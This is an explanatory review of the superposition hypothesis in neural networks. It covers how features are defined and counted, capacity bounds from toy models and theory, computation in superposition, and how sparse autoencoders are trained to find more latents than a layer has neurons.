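# Do small neural networks represent more interpretable features than they have neurons, and how are features counted?

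## What neurons, features and superposition are

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and each number is the output of one neuron. In language models, most neurons do not each stand for a single recognisable property of the input. If every neuron did, a layer of 512 neurons would represent 512 properties, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, could count properties by counting neurons. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, and that each property has its own pattern across many neurons. If that is right, researchers need another way to count properties.

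Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a good inventory of these properties would also let researchers monitor a network for a particular property, or change the network's behaviour predictably by changing that property's value.

### A layer's activations as a sum of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer of d neurons produces d numbers, which form the activation vector. This vector is a point in the activation space, which has d dimensions, with each neuron as one axis.

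A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Few neurons have a short, accurate description. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%.

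These properties are called "features", a term with no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) loosely define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they acknowledge that this is slightly circular. They also considered two other definitions. If a feature were any function of the input, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", and the number of features would be endless. If it were any concept that people understand, the definition would exclude chemical structure that nobody has understood yet, which a network that predicts protein folding may well pick up on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) prefer to define features as the units of a representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. The definitions share the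 idea, which a count needs, that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

The usual way to connect features to neurons is an additive model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use throughout their survey. Each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space. On a given token it also has a value fᵢ, which for most features on most tokens is zero. The activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

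h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

If a token is in a French question and no other feature is active, its activation vector is some amount of the "French" direction plus some amount of the "question" direction. Only this addition has to be linear, but detecting from the raw text that a passage is French can take as much nonlinear computation as the network has.

The formula allows n, the number of features, to exceed d, the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue each get an arrow of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a mixed colour is the sum of its arrows. This arrangement causes two problems. The first is interference, which is error caused by other active features with overlapping directions. For example, projecting pure green onto the red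 arrow gives a reading of −½ for red instead of 0. (A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would remove this particular error.) The second is collisions, where different colours land on the same point. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, lands on the same point as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue.

The collisions disappear if no more than two of the three colours ever occur together, because each point in the plane then matches only one combination of colour amounts. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

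Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Any number of directions can be drawn even in a plane, so having more directions than dimensions is not enough to show it. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition with two conditions: the directions overlap, and a single decoder can recover the value of every feature in the set to within a stated error. To show superposition in a layer with d dimensions, one has to find a set of more than d features that meets both conditions.

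### The assumption that features are directions

The additive model rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that features correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features that networks use are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. There are good counterexamples to the strong version. Two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A GRU, an older kind of network that reads sequences step by step, encodes a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a given counterexample is not one of the features they claim are linear.

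Whether a network appears to represent something can depend heavily on which feature researchers test for. For example, researchers trained a network on records of games of Othello, a board game, and then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input, to test whether it represented the board. Probes that classified stones as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes on the same network that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and data, and whether it is about what someone can read from the activations or what the network goes on to use.

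Seven weekdays on a circle take up two dimensions, but it is unclear whether they count as one feature, two or seven. A method that looks only for single directions will use several to cover a curve, and so report several features where there may be one. Shi and colleagues note that the circle could also arise from correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into the same layer, in which case the higher count would be more accurate. Most published counts set such cases aside and count directions.

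### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* was written because its author kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who treated the two as the same thing.

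A rotation illustrates this, and Shi and colleagues also use this example. In a layer with two neurons and two features, A and B, A at first lies along the first neuron's axis and B along the second's, so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves A to (0.71, 0.71) and B to (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's output is now 0.71 times the difference between the two feature values, and the second's is 0.71 times their sum, so both neurons respond to both features. The layer still holds two features in two dimensions. Their directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back recovers both values exactly.

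Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron, so there is no second dimension to rotate into. Each input is one of four equally common kinds, A, B, C or D, and each kind has a different correct next token. The neuron is either on or off. The training loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

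Suppose the neuron fires only on A. The model then predicts perfectly on A, with a loss of zero. On the other three inputs, the best it can do is give each of the three remaining tokens a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. Suppose instead that the neuron fires on both A and B. Whether it is on or off, two tokens remain possible, so the loss is ln 2 on every input, or about 0.69. Training that lowers the loss will therefore favour the neuron that fires on two unrelated inputs. This is not superposition on any definition, because the neuron still transmits only one yes-or-no distinction, and its output is the same for A and B, so later parts of the network cannot separate them.

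The researchers had tried to build models without superposition, even networks in which only one neuron is active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. That result helped persuade them to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

A neuron can also respond to several features when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on one neuron, and the pressure towards sparse activity during training can keep them there. The forum post adds the example of a network of four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. It uses x + y and x − y to do this, so a person who varies one input at a time finds neurons that respond to both x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions.

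None of this is evidence against superposition. The forum post's author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, and has not shown that anything else causes a substantial share in any real model. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network each explanation accounts for. Counting polysemantic neurons doesn't establish how many features a network represents.

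### Features per neuron and features per dimension

Most current language models are transformers, which have two different places to look for features: the residual stream and the neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer expands the stream vector into a longer one, applies a function such as ReLU to each entry, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP neurons.

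ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so one might expect features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such step. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's coordinates are therefore arbitrary, so a "polysemantic" coordinate is unsurprising. Researchers usually call these coordinates dimensions and keep the word "neuron" for the MLP.

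The two places also differ in width. A single MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Suppose a model has a stream of 1,000 dimensions and an MLP layer of 4,000 neurons, and both represent the same 3,000 features. The MLP layer then has 0.75 features per neuron, so the features could all be at right angles to one another. The stream has three features per dimension, so the features have to overlap, which puts them in superposition. A ratio of features to width therefore means little unless the reader knows where it was measured.

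### What a "number of features" can mean

In a real network nobody hands the researcher a list of features. The common tool for finding candidates is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a long list, or dictionary. Each unit is a latent. A latent may correspond to a feature of the network, to part of one, or to nothing much, and so "number of features" can refer to at least six quantities:

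- How many features a layer could store. This is a question for mathematics and needs no trained network. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, for instance, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to any text, independent of any model, and ask how many neurons it takes to hold a given number of them. The answer changes with how many features are active at once and with how the reader is allowed to decode them.
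- How many latents the researcher allotted. This is a setting, fixed before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of anything from 512 to 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons.
- How many latents are live, meaning that they activate at all on a large sample of text. Some stop activating during training and never recover.
- How many latents are interpretable, meaning that a person or a language model can describe what activates them. This number moves with the judge and the pass mark.
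- How many latents are reproducible, meaning that they turn up again when somebody repeats the training from a different random start.
- How many features the network uses, meaning that changing the feature's value changes the network's output accordingly.

A neuron can be interpretable even when the network relies on it very little. Shi and colleagues report a study by Gurnee and colleagues of single neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both neurons would count as interpretable, but the second would add very little to a count of what the network relies on.

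Published counts differ partly because researchers are answering different questions from this list. One team may report a hundred thousand latents and another a few thousand for the same layer without disagreeing, if the first counts every entry in its dictionary and the second counts only those that passed an interpretability test. The dictionary's size is the easiest of these numbers to obtain and the weakest evidence. As Shi and colleagues point out, the extra width supplies candidate directions, which may or may not be the trained model's own features.

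## How many features a layer could hold

Researchers first studied superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen. Mathematicians have also worked out how the number of features a layer can hold grows with its width. Both kinds of result are about what is possible, which researchers need to know before they can interpret a count from a real network.

### A small network with known features

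The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes n feature values, squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions d, and tries to rebuild them. If f is the list of feature values, the model is:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and column i is the direction wᵢ of feature i. To read feature i back, the model projects h onto wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between f and f̂. The researchers also choose each feature's importance, a weight that multiplies its error, and the sparsity, which is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When a feature isn't zero, its value is a random number between 0 and 1.

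In one experiment, the researchers gave the model five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model learned to give each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

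Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping only the d most important features, however sparse they are, because every extra feature adds interference even when it is the only one active. With the ReLU, negative interference on an inactive feature causes no error. A negative bias also removes small positive interference, although it shrinks the readings of active features too. The remaining errors come mostly from features that are active together, and at 90% sparsity any two given features are both active on only 1% of inputs.

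Features are easy to count in the toy model because a column of W has a length near 1 if training kept the feature and near 0 if it didn't. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing d by this sum gives the dimensions per feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same split in column lengths in its own toy models at various widths. Elhage and colleagues calculated the dimensions per feature for a model with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the ratio fell unevenly, leveling off at 1 and then at ½, where the features formed opposite pairs.

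They also defined a version for a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The denominator measures how many features share the direction. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has two neighbours with an inner product of 0.31 and two with −0.81. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, so each feature has 1/2.5, or two fifths, of a dimension. Trained models clustered at several such fractions:

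| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The fractions for all features add up to at most d. Even the densest arrangement in the table holds fewer than three features per dimension. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that the average version was meant for features of uniform importance and not as a general measure of superposition. Both versions also require W, which nobody has for a real network.

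Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the equal-importance experiment with 20 dimensions, up to 160 features and three random seeds per setting. A control run showed that insufficient training can look like superposition. It had 20 features, so each could have had its own dimension, yet at 99% sparsity about 82% of them appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. The effect disappeared when training ran for 8,000 steps. Rare features occur in few training batches, so their directions had not finished separating in the shorter run.

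Some of Bal's other figures need correcting. The printed formula for Dᵢ uses wᵢ in the denominator without rescaling it to length 1, so a feature with almost no weight can score 1. As a result, at zero sparsity all 160 features in the rerun count as having a dimension of their own, which is impossible in 20 dimensions. Bal also describes an apparently new arrangement at 99% sparsity, where every feature scores about 0.08 but has a squared length of 1.40. Rescaling wᵢ raises the score to about 0.11, close to the 0.125 expected if 160 features shared 20 dimensions equally. This looks like ordinary superposition at around eight features per dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the term "full representation" for this case, in which the model drops no features, and "partial representation" for the case in which it represents more features than dimensions but still drops some.

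### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, h is 0 and the decoder misses both.

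That happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The share of variance that the decoder explains is therefore:

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 if each feature is active a tenth of the time and 0.99 if each is active a hundredth of the time. Recovery gets closer and closer to perfect as the features get rarer.

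A linear decoder does much worse. It can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, which cannot separate f₁ from f₂, and each feature contributes half of the variance of h. The best linear decoder therefore explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Sharing the dimension must also produce less error than giving it all to f₁. If the dimension holds only f₁ and the decoder always outputs 0 for f₂, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the decoder instead outputs the average value of f₂, the error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓.

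The same layer therefore holds two recoverable features for one decoder, but none for the other if recovering a feature means explaining more than half its variance. A researcher who gets a mediocre score from a linear probe could be wrong to conclude that the feature is absent.

### How interference adds up in a wide layer

In wide layers, random directions are nearly at right angles. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, and its square averages 1/d. In 512 dimensions, the inner product's typical size is 1/√512, or about 0.044. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions that can all be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with d. But small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that a layer can hold that many features, because the overlaps of all the active features add up.

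Suppose 20 features are active, each with a value of 1. Projecting the activation vector onto one feature's direction gives 1 plus the sum of its overlaps with the other 19 directions. The overlaps have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of √19 × 0.044, or about 0.19. The result will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2, which is close enough to 1 to recognise the feature as active.

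The inactive features are a bigger problem. Each one picks up noise of about 0.20 from the 20 active features and has roughly a 0.6% chance of reading above 0.5. If the layer has 10,000 features, about 57 inactive ones will pass that threshold on a typical token, nearly three times the number of active features. The number of features active at once matters far more than the total number. If only five are active, the noise falls to 0.10 and an inactive feature passes the threshold about once in 500 tokens.

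In the worst case, 19 typical overlaps all have the same sign and add up to 0.84, almost as much as the feature itself. Random directions are only a reference point, because training can reduce interference by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the toy model's own ReLU readout, with features that are either 0 or 1. They prove that a suitable layer can identify the active features on typical inputs if no more than about d/log n are active at once. For the layer to be right on every input, the limit they prove is closer to √d.

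Their theorems include explicit constants, so they can be applied to a layer of 512 neurons with 4,096 features, for which d/log n is about 62. But even with the directions spread as evenly as possible, the theorem for typical inputs guarantees correct identification 90% of the time for only about two active features. For random directions, the worst-case theorem puts the limit between 1 and 76. These guarantees are mathematically sound, but too loose to determine how many features a layer of this size can hold.

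### Bounds on storing and reading features

The difficulty with holding many features in a layer is reading them out again, not fitting the information in. Specifying which 20 of 100,000 on-or-off features are active takes about 271 bits, and 512 neurons could carry that even if each transmitted only one bit.

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover all n features on every input with at most k of them active. The answer depends on the decoder:

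- With nonlinear decoding, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
- With linear decoding, to within a fixed error ε, a width of order k² log n is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), so the requirement is nearly quadratic in k.

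Doubling the number of active features, k, roughly doubles the required width in the nonlinear case and nearly quadruples it in the linear case. In both cases the total number of features, n, appears only inside a logarithm, so if k stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The nonlinear decoder finds the feature values that could have produced the activation vector and have the smallest sum of absolute values. This requires solving an optimisation problem for every token. A single transformer layer mostly multiplies by a matrix and applies a simple function, so it has no obvious way to do that. The linear bound is therefore more relevant to what the next layer can read directly.

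The factor k² arises because overlaps add up. To keep the combined interference from k features below ε on every input, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k. Random directions have overlaps around 1/√d, so d has to be of order k²/ε². The factor log n accounts for the pair of features with the largest overlap.

Proving that no better arrangement avoids this is harder, because a feature can be read along a different direction from the one that represents it. Garg and colleagues consider the grid of all inner products between reading directions and representing directions. Its rank, the number of independent rows, cannot exceed d. A grid with entries near 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some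 feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. For at least k of those, the interference has the same sign, so an input that activates them together produces an error above ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear decoder does not change the growth rate for on-or-off features. The ReLU made a large difference in the one-dimensional example because the standard there was the average accuracy of the recovered values. If the task is only to tell whether f₁ is active, and at most one feature is active at once, checking whether h is above 0.5 works without a ReLU.

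The proof also matters for removing duplicates from a list of features, because two nearly parallel directions do not necessarily represent the same feature. Garg and colleagues construct layers where different features have almost parallel representing directions, but a linear decoder can still read every feature accurately because each feature's reading direction is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representing directions.

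### Why the bounds do not give a number

A width "of order k² log n" leaves out a constant factor, which at realistic sizes can determine whether a layer holds more features than it has neurons. In their proof, Garg and colleagues show that a random layer works with at least 90% probability if its width is (2k²/ε²)(2 log n + 2.3). For 10,000 features with 20 active at once and an allowed error of 0.5, this comes to about 66,000 neurons. That is more neurons than features, so there is no superposition. For a billion features, the same formula gives only 140,000 neurons, or over 7,000 features per neuron. With two features active at once instead of 20, about 660 neurons are enough for the original 10,000 features.

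The recipe gives a sufficient number of neurons, but a real layer may need far fewer. The recipe has to work for every combination of 20 features, including combinations that never occur in text, whereas a trained network only needs to do well on the inputs it receives.

The exponential growth also depends on holding k, the number of active features, fixed while adding features. If each feature is instead active on a fixed fraction of inputs, k grows with the total number of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that the compressed-sensing bound then allows the number of features to grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, with a multiplier that rises with sparsity. Whether the limit for a real layer is closer to the exponential or the proportional case depends on how rare the additional features are.

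### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. For example, to detect a question in French, a layer has to combine a feature for French text and a feature for questions into a new feature, their logical AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of every pair of n on-or-off features.

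The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or about n²/2 neurons, whereas their construction shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its features are active. To read "A and B", a decoder averages all the neurons connected to both A and B. If both features are active, these neurons all fire. If A is active but B is not, a few may still fire because they connect to a third active feature, but the average stays near zero when few features are active.

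For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log n. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the theorem gives a width that grows roughly as √n (the abstract gives a weaker rate, n^⅔). The growth rate can be misleading here too. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor in the simpler case, (log n)⁸, is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would require 500 billion neurons, so sharing neurons between pairs would require fewer, ignoring the other constants. For 10,000 features, the factor is close to a billion, while one neuron per pair would require only 50 million.

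Errors would accumulate if many such layers followed one another, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with layers that reduce the interference. This lets a deep network of width d emulate a logical circuit with up to about d^1.5 gates per layer on nearly all suitable inputs. In GPT-2 small, slightly changing an activation vector often barely changes the output. They note that this may be a sign of such correction, but consider it weak evidence.

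Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, show that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. They consider an architecture that can be set up to compute any list of n ANDs, in any order. Distinguishing the possible orders takes about n log n bits, which the weights must hold. A network with a fixed number of layers of width d and a fixed number of bits per weight holds only about d² bits, so it can compute at most on the order of d²/log d ANDs, although the same width could store exponentially many features.

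This limit applies to an architecture that must handle the whole family of tasks. A network built for one task may need less, which is why the construction of Hänni and colleagues can compute all pairs with fewer neurons than the limit would suggest. Still, the result is a reason for caution about exponential storage. Garg and colleagues add that a next layer with a few thousand neurons has only a few thousand linear readouts, so it can't pick out exponentially many features one by one.

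### Do trained networks compute this way?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 sparse features, and did find some sharing of neurons between features. Without sharing, the task takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative.

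Later experiments on "compressed computation", which Shi and colleagues review, show how easy it is to misread such a result. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. If each neuron could serve only one feature, the best solution would be to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution would have, and the researchers took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

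Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network had a connection that bypassed the neurons, and a fixed random embedding that slightly mixed the features. They showed algebraically that the neurons' real task was to output the ReLU of each feature plus a small linear mixture of all the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared, even when they started from a network that had already learned to exploit the mixture. Their curves come from single training runs, and the researchers do not fully explain how the network used the mixture. Still, the original loss comparison is no longer evidence for computation in superposition.

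Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the network on the clean task, without the bypass. With squared error as the loss, the network served half of the features and dropped the others, as the simple solution predicts. When they raised the error to a higher power, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

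This last experiment is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, because it identifies the mechanism and tests it by intervention. The outputs had only about 81% of the correct slope. The choice of loss mattered on this task, but the absolute-value network shows that squared error does not always prevent sharing. We cannot infer from these small networks how much of a language model's computation works this way, because a language model is trained to predict tokens, not to reproduce a list of features.

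### From capacity to a count

The capacity results show that a layer of 512 neurons can represent more than 512 features, and that later layers can read them, provided that few are active at once. A feature count is therefore not wrong merely because it exceeds the number of neurons.

They do not give a useful upper limit for a particular layer. To calculate one, a researcher would need to know how many features are active per token, which features occur together, how much error later layers tolerate, and how those layers read the features. All of these are unknown for a trained network. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If many features are active most of the time, a layer has much less room for superposition.

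A network also may not use all the capacity it has. In Bal's toy model with 32 features of declining importance and eight dimensions, training kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important, although nobody had specified which ones to drop. Conversely, being able to read a feature from a layer doesn't show that the network learned it or uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear decoder can read the AND of every pair of sparse features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. No training has taken place in that layer, and nothing later in the network uses the ANDs.

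## Training a dictionary with more entries than neurons

Several choices in training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can each change how many latents it ends up with and what they respond to.

### Where to read the activations, and how many to collect

Bricken and colleagues used the activations of neurons in an MLP layer, after the ReLU. This is a natural place to test whether a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because the neurons there are not arbitrary coordinates. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also used the residual stream. For GPT-4, they chose a layer five sixths of the way through the network,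 which they hoped would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

A direction written into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, SAEs trained on successive layers can each learn it. Adding up their latents to get a total for the whole network would count that feature several times.

SAEs also need a lot of text. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages and kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors and trained on about 8 billion, using each once. More data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. One likely reason is that rare features need large samples. A feature active on one token in 10 million turns up about 800 times in 8 billion vectors.

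Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the number of latents, or dictionary entries, so doubling the dictionary's size required about 50% more tokens. They expect this relation to fail eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would shrink towards zero as the dictionary grew.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

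An SAE has two parts. For an activation vector h with d entries and a dictionary of m latents, the encoder and decoder that Bricken and colleagues use are:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_dec, which starts out near the centre of the data. It projects the result onto one reading direction per latent, adds a bias for each, and sets negative values to zero. This produces z, a list of m latent values, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the results. Its output has the same form as the additive model of features, with learned directions in place of the unknown ones.

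Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of this loss over all the vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which shrinks the latent values and pushes many of them to zero. The researcher sets its strength, λ. The columns of W_dec must have length 1, because otherwise training could halve every latent value and double every column. That would halve the penalty without setting any more latent values to zero.

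Cunningham and colleagues use the same directions for encoding and decoding, which saves memory and makes clear which direction belongs to each latent. This did not hurt their results on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder directions differ. In their trained SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions further apart, which reduced confusion between the latents. The construction by Garg and colleagues relies on the same arrangement.

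The loss doesn't include the network's output, so a latent's effect on the output can later serve as an independent test. But squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a case from work by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. On tokens after the first, replacing the activations along that direction with ones from other inputs barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained instead to preserve the output and later activations had two latents there.

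### Why sparsity makes the problem soluble

With 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, finding z from h means solving 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns. These equations have infinitely many solutions, but requiring z to be sparse can leave only one. If two different sets of k latents both reconstruct the same vector exactly, subtracting one solution from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. In 512 dimensions, directions without special alignments can cancel only if at least 513 of them are combined, so at most one solution can have 256 or fewer active latents. The practical limit is lower because real reconstructions are approximate and some directions nearly line up.

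Knowing that only one sparse solution exists doesn't help much in finding it. There are nearly 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 20 latents out of 4,096, and the exact problem has no known efficient method in general. The directions are unknown too, so an SAE has to learn them from many vectors at once.

Classical dictionary learning methods search for a sparse solution step by step. Bricken and colleagues tried several before settling on the SAE, whose encoder just multiplies by one matrix and applies a ReLU. This takes little enough compute to run on billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the network itself cannot access. An MLP layer does much the same computation as the encoder, so a property that only an elaborate solver can extract may be useless to the next layer, and counting it would inflate the total. The argument is plausible, though Shi and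 colleagues note that a later paper that repeats it leaves the empirical test open. Even with a weak encoder, the network may not use the features the encoder finds.

### The size of the dictionary

Researchers choose the dictionary size, m, before training, so it is not a finding about how many features the network represents. Cunningham and colleagues set m to R times the layer's width, and used R = 2 for one set of results.

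Good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary is the right size either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each possible vector its own latent, but would reveal no structure. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, its creators warned that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

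### Ways to limit the active latents

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a token, small. But L0 doesn't change when an active latent's value changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty does provide one, so it is used instead, but it also makes the latents' values too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a single latent with value z accounts for an amount a of the vector, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature with a value of 1 gets a latent value of 0.9, and a feature with a value below 0.1 gets a latent value of 0.

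Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced the gated SAE in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to correct this shrinkage. One part of its encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates their values, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. At typical settings, the gated SAE needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Shi and colleagues report that most of the gain came from better directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage.

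Interference can also make a latent active when its feature is absent. Suppose a latent reads 1 when its feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent. A ReLU lets the 0.2 through. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes this false activation but also cuts the true reading to 0.7. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, the readings become 0 and 1. Training sets a separate threshold for each latent, using a loss that penalises L0 directly. A small change to a threshold makes no difference on most tokens, so training estimates the gradient from readings close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as gated and TopK SAEs at the same L0, and latents from all three were about equally interpretable.

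TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can set L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. However, every token then gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection, so that a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

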